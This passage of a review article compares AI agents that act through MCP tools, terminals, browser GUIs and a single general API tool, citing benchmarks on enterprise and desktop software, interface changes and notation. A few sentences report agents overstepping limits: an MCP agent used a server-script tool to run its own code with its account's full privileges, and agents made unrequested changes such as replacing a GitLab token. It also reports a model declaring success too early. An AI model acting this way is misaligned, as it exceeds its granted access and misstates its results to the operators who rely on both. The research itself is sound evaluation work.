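| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

With three of the four models, the browser and terminal agents succeeded about equally often, but the browser agents cost between two and eight times as much. The MCP agents look cheap only if the cost of their failures is ignored. With Sonnet 4.6, each completed task cost about $1.55 with MCP tools, $0.77 with the terminal and $4.56 with the browser.

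The MCP results also varied widely by system. ServiceNow's server offered 83 tools, and agents succeeded on 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks, depending on the model. GitLab's offered 81 tools, and agents succeeded on 45.2% to 48.9%. ERPNext's offered only seven, but agents had the highest success rates there, at 55.6% to 68.9%.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) notes that when a catalogue is long, putting every tool's schema in the prompt can exceed the model's capacity, slow it down and make it choose worse tools. But length can't explain the difference between ServiceNow and GitLab, because their catalogues were almost equally long.

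### Operations that nobody had included

One of the tasks was to order an iPad Pro from ServiceNow's internal shop for staff. The MCP agent found the iPad but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket instead and failed. Eleven of the 83 tools concerned this shop. They could list and edit products and reorganise the categories, which is useful to someone who runs the shop, but none could place an order. MCP agents failed all 90 ordering tasks with every model. On average, browser agents completed 90.6% of them and terminal agents 96.1%.

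The server also had no tools for reading dashboard charts, acting as another user, or handling hardware assets and problem records. In all, 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed something the catalogue lacked. GitLab's server could not star a project or add a member to one. ERPNext's server could not delete records, but that affected only ten tasks.

The researchers then recalculated the results for the 444 tasks that all three kinds of agent could in principle complete. With Sonnet 4.6, the MCP agent's success rate rose from 32.9% to 51.6%, while the terminal agent's stayed at 72.7%. Missing operations therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two agents. On the 120 ServiceNow tasks in this subset, the MCP agent completed only 24.2%, compared with 66.7% for the browser agent and 75.8% for the terminal agent.

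Many of the remaining failures came from missing inputs. A tool for reporting an IT fault might accept only a handful of fields even though the API accepts dozens, and an agent that needs one of the others can't complete the task. A shop's `cancel_order` tool would have the same defect if it had no input for the refund method.

These gaps also made the MCP agents unreliable. Each type of ServiceNow task came in ten versions, with different records and values. No MCP agent completed all ten versions of any type, whichever model it used. The terminal agent with Opus 4.6 completed all ten for about 40% of the types, which is still low for an agent that people might want to leave unsupervised.

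### One general tool in place of 83

The terminal agent had two advantages over the MCP agent. It could call any operation in the API, and it had a command line and files to work with. To separate these advantages, the researchers built a fourth agent with a single tool, `api_call`, which sends any request to the system's API. This agent had no command line or files. In the online shop, it could cancel order 1042 like this:

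```
api_call("POST", "/orders/1042/cancel",
         { "reason": "changed_mind" })
```

The results with Sonnet 4.6 were as follows.

| Agent | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MCP tools | 11.5% | 45.2% | 55.6% | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| Browser | 72.4% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Terminal | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| `api_call` | 72.6% | 80.8% | 68.1% | 73.5% | $0.15 |

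An agent with one general tool, `api_call`, closed the entire gap between the MCP agent and the terminal agent, and it was the cheapest option. With Opus 4.6, it scored 79.2% at $0.25 per task. The terminal agent's lead therefore came mostly from unrestricted API access, and the command line added little on these tasks. An MCP server could also offer a tool like `api_call`, so the low MCP scores reflect these particular catalogues and are poor evidence against MCP as a protocol.

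ERPNext's server already worked partly this way. Three of its seven tools could read, create or update records of any type, and two others could look up the available record types and their fields. An agent could use the same tool to create an invoice or a supplier, and look up the necessary fields as it went. That is probably why MCP agents did best on ERPNext, although its tasks were also different.

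The command line would matter more in larger jobs. A terminal agent can update a hundred records with one short script, while an agent with `api_call` must make a separate call for each record and read every response. Few of the benchmark's tasks were large enough to show this.

A narrow catalogue doesn't necessarily make an agent safer, because the agent can sometimes get around its limits. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent did this by using a tool that creates scripts on the server, which let it run its own code with all the privileges of its account. The researchers recommend restricting the account's permissions instead of relying on the list of tools.

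However, agents can do worse with a single tool than with several. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) offered agents the same functions as eight to ten narrow tools, four broader ones, two, or one. They ran 81 tasks in nine simulated settings, such as a smart home and a farm, with nine small models of 0.3 to 21 billion parameters. Task completion was highest with four tools, 16.4% higher than with the narrow tools and 33.6% higher than with the single tool. In 28.2% of the single-tool runs, the model answered without calling the tool.

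The four-tool version also tended to need fewer calls. Securing a house for the night took eight calls with the narrow tools but three with the broader ones, because one of the broader tools could set the mode of a whole room. The agent therefore had fewer tools to choose from and fewer steps to get wrong, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

The models' familiarity with the interface is probably more important than their size in explaining why a single tool did badly in the smart-home experiment and well in the ServiceNow study. ServiceNow's API has real addresses and fields that a model may have seen in training, while Paschalides and colleagues invented the actions for their smart-home tool. Small models may also need more guidance, but *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* also tested Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, which are not much larger than the largest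 model in the smart-home experiment. With both, terminal agents that had to construct their own API calls beat MCP agents by about 23 percentage points.

### What the models already knew

`api_call` is less self-describing than any of the catalogues it outperformed. Its schema names no ServiceNow operations, and the agent was instructed to rely on its own knowledge of the API. The terminal agent was also working with a familiar service, but it got a little more help from sample calls that showed the address of one ServiceNow table and how to filter and sort its records.

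Another experiment in the study gives some idea of how much the model knew. A terminal agent with Sonnet 4.6 went through each system's tasks once and could keep notes, called "skills" in the study, to reuse in later tasks.

| System | Files of notes | Success without notes | Success with notes | Cost without notes | Cost with notes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ServiceNow | 11 | 73.6% | 77.0% | $0.78 | $0.44 |
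| GitLab | 2 | 76.5% | 78.1% | $0.28 | $0.31 |
| ERPNext | 25 | 67.6% | 72.9% | $0.46 | $0.35 |

The two GitLab files contained the undocumented name of a project template and the numbers for different access levels. The researchers conclude that the model already knew most of what it needed about GitLab's API, which is popular and well documented. That seems likely, but they also describe the GitLab tasks as more straightforward, so the agent may have had less to learn. The sizes of the gains are also rough, because they depend on task order and come from one model.

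Most of the notes covered things that a good description could have included, such as valid values and the field behind each label on the page. In ERPNext, for example, setting the field `so_required` to 1 allows a customer to be invoiced without a sales order, though the name suggests that it makes one mandatory. In one task, an agent without documentation left the field at 0 and failed, while an agent that had read the documentation got it right.

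But documentation helped only on some systems. With Sonnet 4.6, it raised the terminal agent's success rate on ERPNext by 4.7 percentage points and lowered it on ServiceNow by 6.3. Each page of ERPNext's documentation explains one type of record and how to create it. ServiceNow's API pages list every operation without indicating which one suits a common job.

In one example, an agent had to order a laptop with certain software. It spent 12 of its 19 calls searching the documentation, then followed the instructions for adding an item to a basket and checking out. The order went through without the software. An agent with no documentation found a single operation that ordered the laptop with all its options, and finished in 7 calls.

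All three systems have public documentation, so we can't tell from the study how agents would cope with a company's private software or a small shop's own API. With only `api_call`, an agent would have to guess the addresses, so even an incomplete catalogue might be more useful than unrestricted access. ERPNext's design, which combines a few general tools with a way to look up record types, looks better suited to such services. The drone experiment described earlier used a similar design, with four general tools and a description of each device. To test this directly, researchers could rename all of ERPNext's record types and fields, so that training no longer helped, and compare agents with and without the lookup tools.

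Guessing also causes problems on a live service. The three systems refused 31% of the terminal agents' attempts to change something, compared with 2% of the MCP agents' attempts. A refused request usually does no harm, but some wrong guesses succeed. When a GitLab task asked only for the token that gives access to a news feed, agents with three of the four models tried to replace the token. Terminal agents rarely made unrequested changes, doing so in 9 of 465 attempts at tasks that asked only for information.

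### Desktop programs

Coverage matters just as much in desktop software. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*GUI vs. CLI*, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 programs, including LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the sound editor Audacity. GUI agents saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. Command-line agents had ready-made commands for each program, from a project called CLI-Anything. They could inspect files in other ways but had to make all changes through these commands. Both kinds of agent had the same goals, starting states and final checks.

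The best GUI agent, which used GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2% in less than half the time. The gap is much wider when both agents use the same model. With the command line, GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 25.2%, compared with 49.1% on the screen.

Zhou and colleagues found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. In a sample of 80 failed command-line runs, they attributed 93.8% to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. For example, agents could not add chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity because the commands did not reliably save the labels in the project. But the commands for the diagram editor draw.io could create pages, shapes and connections directly. Command-line agents used them to build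 a four-page diagram, while GUI agents ran out of steps partway through.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands and add missing ones until the commands could satisfy every condition in the tests. The command-line agent's success rate rose to 69.3%, ten percentage points above the best GUI agent's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is an upper limit, because the repairs used the tests' conditions, which developers of a real catalogue wouldn't have.

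Incomplete coverage was only part of the problem, because the agent still failed 31% of the tasks after the repairs, when the commands could satisfy every condition. Its success rate on spreadsheets fell from 47.2% to 41.7%. On web tasks it stayed at 35.3%, far below the 88.2% that GPT-5.4 achieved on the screen.

The GUI agents failed for different reasons. They mostly had trouble carrying out long sequences of actions or finding the right control. On 176 tasks, step-by-step instructions that named the menus and buttons to use raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though they cut the average time by a fifth.

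The gap was smaller when the command-line agent had more freedom. In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could combine the CLI-Anything commands with ordinary shell commands and Python. It completed 67.2% of 343 tasks this way, compared with 73.0% through the screen, and took 141 seconds per task instead of 622. The gap was about 6 points, compared with 24 in Zhou and colleagues' test. The tasks differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern resembles the result for `api_call`.

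The choice of tasks can also determine which interface does better. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every command-line agent beat every GUI agent on 45 phone tasks that the researchers had selected to suit the command line.

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared GUI, MCP and hybrid agents on 201 tasks in ten open-source programs, including Visual Studio Code and the 3D editor Blender. All used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The "GUI" agent could also run shell commands, so its results don't come only from using the screen.

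| Steps a person needs | Tasks | GUI | MCP | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All tasks | 201 | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

Yan and colleagues attribute 48% of the MCP agent's failures to missing tools. If it had completed all of those tasks, its overall success rate would have been about 76%, slightly above the hybrid agent's. The MCP agent did better than the GUI agent on the longest tasks, but by only about two tasks out of 45. The GUI agent's slowness may have contributed to this gap, since the researchers stopped every attempt after five minutes.

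### Actions that need the screen

A better catalogue doesn't help if the underlying API lacks the operation. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, a feature called impersonation. The terminal agent sent a request to what looked like the right address and received a success code, but nothing changed, because impersonation depends on cookies in the browser session. Browser agents, which can do it in two clicks, completed 95% of the impersonation tasks on average, while terminal and MCP agents completed none.

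An API can also lack operations for work done in a drag-and-drop editor. In ServiceNow's Flow Designer, for example, a user might build a workflow that emails a colleague a daily list of urgent faults. A browser agent can use the editor, but the public API has no operation for creating such workflows. The benchmark contained no tasks of this kind, so its scores don't reflect this limitation.

Dashboard charts are a less clear case. As with GitLab's totals, a terminal agent has to reconstruct the values shown on screen, and it may get a different answer because of rounding. Yet browser agents completed only 36.2% of these tasks and terminal agents 39.1%, so reading the values directly gave browser agents no advantage.

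Terminal agents did better than browser agents when they had to put together a request with many parts. They completed 89.0% of the tasks that involved creating a record through a ServiceNow form, compared with 67.0% for browser agents. Over the whole benchmark, the difference was statistically significant in only seven of 18 categories, with terminal agents ahead in four and browser agents in three.

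### Agents that can use both

With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 243 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks and the browser agent solved 239. Both agents solved 188 of the tasks, the terminal agent alone solved another 55, and the browser agent alone solved another 51. At least one agent therefore solved 294 tasks, or 89.1%. A hybrid agent that always chose the right interface could have beaten either agent by more than 15 percentage points.

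This figure probably overstates what choosing well can achieve. Results vary between runs, so taking the better of two runs by the terminal agent would also give more than 243. Luck may explain some of the 106 tasks that only one agent solved. It clearly doesn't explain the ones that involve impersonation, but there are only ten of those.

The actual hybrid agent with Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks, slightly fewer than either agent alone, at $3.02 per task. Its instructions recommended the terminal for working with data, but 82% of its calls went to the browser. To filter a list, it often made 30 to 50 browser calls when a terminal agent could do the same thing in a few requests. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid agent solved 83.0% at $2.57 per task, compared with 79.1% for the terminal agent and 77.6% for the browser agent. The researchers recommend starting with the API and switching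 to the browser only for the kinds of tasks known to need it.

A weaker model may do worse with tools than without them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 desktop tasks. When MCP tools were added to the screen, the success rate of the version that reasons before acting rose from 30.5% to 34.5%, but the other version's rate fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. That version tended to ignore useful tools, sometimes called tools that didn't exist, and more often declared success too early. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), an earlier study on the same benchmark, tools improved accuracy for most models.

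Even the reasoning version called a tool in only 24% of the tasks for which a suitable one was available. It never called one for the media player VLC, where 16 of 17 tasks had a suitable tool. Its VLC success rate still rose from 24.7% to 40.0% when the tools were available, so at least some of the model's overall gain can't have come from using them. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and random variation.

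Training a model to call more tools doesn't necessarily help either. When Fan and colleagues rewarded tool calls during training, tool use in spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%, but accuracy on new tasks didn't improve. *ToolCUA* (2026) reports a more suitable measure that credits a model for using tools when they help and avoiding them when they don't.

A hybrid agent also has to decide whether to look at the screen after a tool call. Skipping the screenshot saves tokens, and the tool's text result is often enough. But a find-and-replace tool may return a success message after replacing nothing, and then only a screenshot would show the agent that the document is unchanged.

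## Do better screen-using models remove the difference?

Some of the screen's disadvantages in these comparisons may have come from the models tested, many of which are now outdated. Recent tests suggest that a strong model loses little accuracy by using a screen if the screen offers the same operations as the API. Using the screen still costs more. It is much less clear whether agents cope better with changes to an API than with changes to a page.

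### Desktop accuracy since 2024

OSWorld tests agents on a real Linux desktop. The agent sees screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard, and a script checks the result. In the original study, as Zhu and Cai note, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces later results that the benchmark's own team has verified. These are the scores of Anthropic's models when they could use only the screen and had up to 100 steps:

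| Model | Date of result | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The overall leader in August, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%, but it could also write and run code.

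*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reported higher scores in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached 91.6% on 50 tasks chosen to represent the whole benchmark. That figure includes partial credit, so it isn't directly comparable with the 86.0%. On OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 76.9%.

The best screen agents now score higher on OSWorld than the people in the original study. But these scores don't show whether the gap between interfaces has closed, because a model that has become better at using screens may also have become better at calling APIs. Measuring the gap requires testing the same model with both interfaces.

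### The same operations behind a screen and an API

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran such a test at Carnegie Mellon University. They had built four programs for research competitions in navigation and image analysis. For each program, the same Gemini Flash model used the same operations through either a GUI or a text API. Each task has its own measure, scored from 0 to 100.

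| Task | Text API | GUI | GUI minus API |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find a place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Find a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Mark part of a scanned room | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Mark moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The comparison is well matched, and it suggests that clicking and typing no longer cost a good model much accuracy in themselves.

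However, the researchers designed the programs for an agent, with controls for only these tasks. Ordinary office software has many more menus and settings for an agent to get lost in. Much of the difficulty here lay in interpreting videos and pictures of rooms, which an API doesn't make easier. The scores come from subsets of the competitions' validation tasks, and the main text gives no sample sizes, so the four-point loss could be due to chance. Aggarwal and Welleck also argue in the paper that computer-use agents should take over robotics tasks, which gives them a stake in the GUI doing well.

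Aggarwal and Welleck set out to compare successive generations of Gemini Flash, but their table has only one pair of scores for each task, so it shows no trend. For that, they cite their own *Programming with Pixels* (2026), a study of software engineering. They say the gap between agents that had only a GUI and agents that also had help from an API narrowed across Claude generations. They also cite *ApprenticeBench* (2026), from the AI company NeoCognition, which they say found that the strongest agents did at least as well through GUIs. They give no figures for either study.

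The enterprise software tests described earlier support the same conclusion for commercial programs, since browser and terminal agents succeeded about equally often with three of the four models. *ASIL* (2026) compared screenshots with structured data and commands on 380 tasks, but it is less useful here because only the agents with the structured interface received hints about what the final check would look for. The paper acknowledges that its main comparison doesn't isolate the interface.

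### Why the screen still costs more

As in the tests on websites, an agent that works through the screen takes more steps than one that calls an API, and has more to read at each step. In Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, an agent working on an administration panel used 53 steps and 551,000 tokens through the screen, compared with 8 calls and 12,000 tokens through an API. That is 6.6 times as many steps and about 6.9 times as many tokens per step, or about 46 times as many tokens in total. This factor may be unusually high, because Reflex promotes automatically generated APIs and the comparison covered only one panel. In the enterprise tests, browser agents cost about two to eight times as much as terminal agents.

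A better model can take fewer steps, partly because it makes fewer mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on OSWorld at different levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, the model sometimes repeated an action that had already failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. Raising the effort to medium cut the average number of steps from 56.0 to 32.5 and the time per task from 492 to 268 seconds. The score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%.

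An agent can also send several actions at once when it doesn't need to see the screen between them. GPT-6 Astra, at its low setting, needed an average of only 5.9 such batches per OSWorld task. At a higher setting, limiting the model to one action at a time left its score at 91.6% but raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds.

Faster desktop software did not shorten tasks. In the normal setup, GPT-6 Astra took 89.5 seconds per task, and the desktop accounted for only about 13 of those seconds. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the desktop's share to 0.3 seconds, but the total rose to 99.0. Screenshots now sometimes arrived before the program had reacted. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another almost six seconds later. An API usually responds once it has carried out or rejected a request, so an agent has less need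 to guess when to check the result.

In absolute terms, using a screen can be cheap. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached its 91.6% at $0.11 per task, and GPT-6 Astra reached the same score at $0.71. Both took about two minutes per task. Someone cancelling a single order could reasonably ignore a cost of 11 cents. Longer jobs can cost much more. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% at $7.39 and 15 minutes per task.

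None of the agents in *cua-speedrun* called the applications' own APIs, so the study can't show what the same tasks would have cost through them. Cheaper models don't necessarily narrow the cost gap between screen agents and API agents, because they cut the cost of both.

### When a website changes its design

Vision seems to make small models more sensitive to redesigns, based on results from TIMEWARP, for which Ishmam and Marino built six designs of the same websites. Some older designs had the search box at the bottom of the page or long articles without a table of contents, while one modern shop had pop-up advertisements. People succeeded on about 97% of tasks with nearly every design. The table gives each model's success rate on its worst and best designs. The marked screenshots had a label on each element that the agent could use.

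| Model | HTML | Accessibility tree | Marked screenshots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 20.4–27.8% | 19.4–27.5% | 2.6–21.4% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 10.4–15.2% | 9.4–16.5% | 1.3–12.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6–19.7% | 15.2–21.7% | 7.4–14.8% |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that text is more robust than vision because the code behind a page changes less than its appearance. The results for the two Qwen models fit that explanation well, but with Gemma the range for marked screenshots was hardly wider than for HTML. Results varied less with plain screenshots than with marked ones, but the Qwen models completed almost no tasks with plain screenshots, so their success rates could not fall much.

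An agent that reads a page as text can still overfit to one design. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, which read the accessibility tree, on the oldest design only. It then scored 23.0% on that design, but its score on a modern one fell from 18.8% before training to 9.7%. After training on five designs, it scored 29.7% on a sixth it had never seen, almost as high as on the other five.

These are all small open models. TIMEWARP shows that redesigns can make screen agents perform worse, but it has no API version of its websites, so it doesn't show whether an API agent would have been affected less.

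### Renamed fields and similar tools

APIs change too. Hypermedia was supposed to let clients keep working when addresses changed, and a schema that the agent reads at run time might do the same for renamed inputs. If the shop renames `reason` to `cancel_reason`, a program with the old name in its code will fail until a programmer updates it, but a model that reads the new schema can use the new name.

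In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 300 conversations in which it had to call a tool. They made three kinds of change that left the tool's function the same. Renaming inputs lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, adding examples with outdated names to the description lowered it by 1.3 points, and adding another tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7 points.

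The model therefore coped well with renamed inputs when it had the new schema. But no runs tested it with only the old schema, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the new one helped. The effect of the extra tool is also hard to generalise, because every conversation originally had exactly one tool and the addition gave the model its first chance to choose the wrong one. The changes were artificial, but when Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked 11 real changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, nine were the same as their changes or close to them. The other two were larger restructurings, which the experiment didn't cover.

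*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on several versions of 123 MCP servers, also finds that added tools cause serious problems. Unlike Chattopadhyay and colleagues, it finds that modified tools do too. Removing redundant tools or inputs had almost no effect.

A schema is also useful after a mistake. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a program that compared each call with the current schema. If a required field was missing, for example, the program sent the model a list of errors and let it try again. If the model had not named a tool, it first had to pick one from the list. These are the success rates after the changes, including a second test of 200 single requests with more severe changes:

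| Test | No second attempt | Second attempt with schema errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Single requests | 58.0% | 80.5% |

In a separate set of runs, a second attempt without the error list gained only one or two percentage points. Second attempts with the list fixed 19 of the 22 conversations and 33 of the 45 single requests that the changes had broken. They also fixed some calls that had been wrong before the changes, so some of the improvement is unrelated to changing interfaces. The repairs used between a third and a half as many tokens as the original calls.

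This is the clearest evidence so far that a machine-readable description helps an agent after a change. A page has no exact equivalent. A form can reject missing values, but the page still accepts a click on the wrong button as valid. Zhu and Cai make the related point that a service can check an operation and enforce its rules more easily when an agent uses a typed call than when it works through a screen.

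The method's benefit depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 percentage points under the more severe changes, so the method had little to repair. Llama-4-Scout often failed to name a tool at all, and the method recovered only 1 of its 11 broken requests.

Agents that save notes about a tool can also miss a change that the current schema shows. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an API change can invalidate an agent's stored examples, and that developers rarely check such notes against the current version. An agent whose saved example uses `reason` may keep using that old name unless something prompts it to reread the schema.

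No published experiment appears to change both a service's page and its API and compare how well the same model performs with each. Studies of pages and studies of tools use different models, tasks and kinds of change, so comparing a drop of 4.7 points in one with a range of 18.8 points in another doesn't show which interface is more fragile.

### When a new version is easier to use

Software changes aren't always harmful. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave agents the same 255 tasks with four releases of each of six desktop programs. The agents used only programming interfaces, and the researchers had checked that every task was possible in every release. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

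Both models tested did better with the newest release of every program than with the oldest. The largest gains were in the mapping program QGIS, where DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 41% to 69% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 65%. One task was to divide countries into GDP bands of equal width. With the old release, the agent tried to build eleven bands by hand and failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. The new release had a single operation for this, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 input tokens.

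QGIS grew from 272 to 440 processing operations over the four releases, so a longer list evidently doesn't have to hurt. A new operation can help if it does exactly what the user wants, but it may cause confusion if it only resembles an existing tool.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to better self-description. Later releases made operations easier to find while the program was running, and QGIS's descriptions grew by an average of 20% per function. They also credit higher-level operations like the one for GDP bands. But their figures don't separate the two causes well. In QGIS, Haiku spent as many turns exploring the newest release as the oldest but used 30% fewer operations, while DeepSeek spent 31% fewer turns exploring but used slightly more operations. The figures also cover only tasks that a model solved in all four releases, so they exclude the tasks that account for the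 improvement.

Giving agents the official documentation produced no consistent gain. Wu and colleagues then generated new interfaces for these six programs and two others, with clearly specified commands grouped by the objects they affect. Many had matching commands for reading a value back after changing it. With DeepSeek, success rose from 68.5% to 72.3%, and tokens per task fell from 84,400 to 22,600. When the researchers told agents not to use the reading commands, success dropped to 60.3%. Checking results may therefore have mattered at least as much as clearer descriptions. Agents did worse with the new interfaces than with the original ones in Blender and FreeCAD, partly because the new ones lacked some operations.

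### Changes that a schema doesn't show

A tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same. Suppose the shop starts refunding cancelled orders as store credit instead of money. The `cancel_order` tool would keep its name and inputs, every call would pass the schema check, and the agent might never tell the shopper about the change. An agent using the page would notice only if the shop had updated the page's text.

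*ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to 16 MCP servers over 77 days. The responses of seven tools changed, although every server kept the same recorded version number. The study did not establish whether the changes were harmless updates, so it can't show how often such changes would mislead an agent.

A note about what has changed can help catch these problems. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. After some of these changes, old code still ran but produced different results. In one example, a priority that used to appear as "Priority.HIGH" appeared as 3. The researchers listed possible fixes for the affected programs, and 41% of the wrong ones passed tests with typical inputs. Adding one input written using the release note reduced this to 6.5%. These tests were for code repairs before release,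 and an agent in the middle of cancelling an order would seldom have the chance to run one.

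## How much do the form and wording of a description matter?

A service can offer the same operation under a different name, with a longer or shorter description, or as a command instead of an MCP tool. These choices don't change what an agent can do, but they can change how often it succeeds and how much it costs to run. Some small models are very sensitive to them. The evidence for stronger models is thinner and suggests that these choices affect cost more than success.

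### The same operations as tools and as commands

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* isolates the form with a method called MICA (Matched Interface Comparison and Analysis). MICA takes one list of operations for each test environment and generates both an MCP version and a command-line version from it. To search for a shirt in WebShop, an agent writes one of these:

```
{"name": "webshop__search",
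 "arguments": {"query": "dress shirt"}}

bench webshop search --query 'dress shirt'
```

The software translates either one into the same internal action, then checks and runs it the same way. The commands are specific to the test, so models can't have learned them in training as they might have learned those of a popular program. The comparison is therefore about notation and leaves out the main advantage of the terminal agents described earlier.

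Six models attempted 134 tasks in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 100 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. These are their scores out of 100, with commands first and MCP second:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
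| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

MCP scored higher in 8 of the 18 comparisons, so neither form is better in general. Thirteen of the differences are under five points, which is small for about 100 tasks. Qwen3-14B's drop in ALFWorld, from 56.7 to 20.1 with MCP, is an outlier. Even the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored twice as high with the same tools. A particular combination of model and notation can evidently perform very poorly, and a developer who tested only in WebShop would not have seen this.

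### Choosing an action and writing it down

An agent might correctly decide to cancel order 1042 but leave a bracket out of the call, or it might write a correctly formatted call that cancels order 1024 instead. MICA distinguishes these failures by comparing the operation and inputs the agent chose, as well as whether the software could read the text.

In one WebShop task, both versions of the agent chose to search for men's dress shirts. The apostrophe in "men's" ended the quoted text in the non-MCP agent's command too early, so the software rejected it. That agent tried again without the apostrophe but eventually ran out of steps. The MCP agent didn't have this problem and completed the task.

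Behaviour diverged in 94.3% of the 2,004 pairs of episodes, usually near the beginning. The first difference was usually in which action the agent chose, and less often in how it wrote the action, so the notation seems to affect decisions as well as syntax. But a single different step counts as a divergence, and most tasks can be done in more than one way. The 94.3% figure would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as how often two wordings of the same MCP tools lead to different behaviour.

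The researchers also froze 338 moments from the tasks and mixed parts of the two interfaces, varying how the operations were presented, how the model had to write its action, and how it received feedback. For Qwen3-32B in ALFWorld, changing only the required notation from MCP to commands raised the share of unusable answers from about 1% to 87%. But in complete ALFWorld tasks, only 5.7% of that model's attempts with commands failed. The frozen moments must differ a good deal from ordinary steps, so the 87% is not a good estimate of everyday failure rates.

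The separation also led to a repair method called DART. After an error, the model states its intended operation and inputs in a neutral format. The software then holds that choice fixed while the model rewrites the call, with one further correction if necessary. In one example, an agent trying to put a mug in a coffee machine had left the inputs outside the call's "arguments" field. With DART, it corrected the call instead of switching to a different action, as it might otherwise have done.

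The researchers tested DART only with Gemini-2.5-Flash. With MCP, scores rose by 9.0 points in ALFWorld, 4.4 in WebShop and 5.3 in ScienceWorld, while token use fell by 4,300 to 27,100 per task. With commands, the gains were 1.5, 0.8 and 6.7 points, and token use changed little or rose slightly. The WebShop gain with MCP is a bit puzzling because only about three of Gemini's MCP calls failed across all 100 tasks in the main experiment, which leaves very little for a repair method to fix.

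### Does the effect hold for stronger models?

None of MICA's six models was among the leading ones of 2026. The most successful of them, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, was also among the least affected by the choice of notation, with differences of at most 3.8 points. This suggests that stronger models can handle either notation, but one model isn't enough to establish it.

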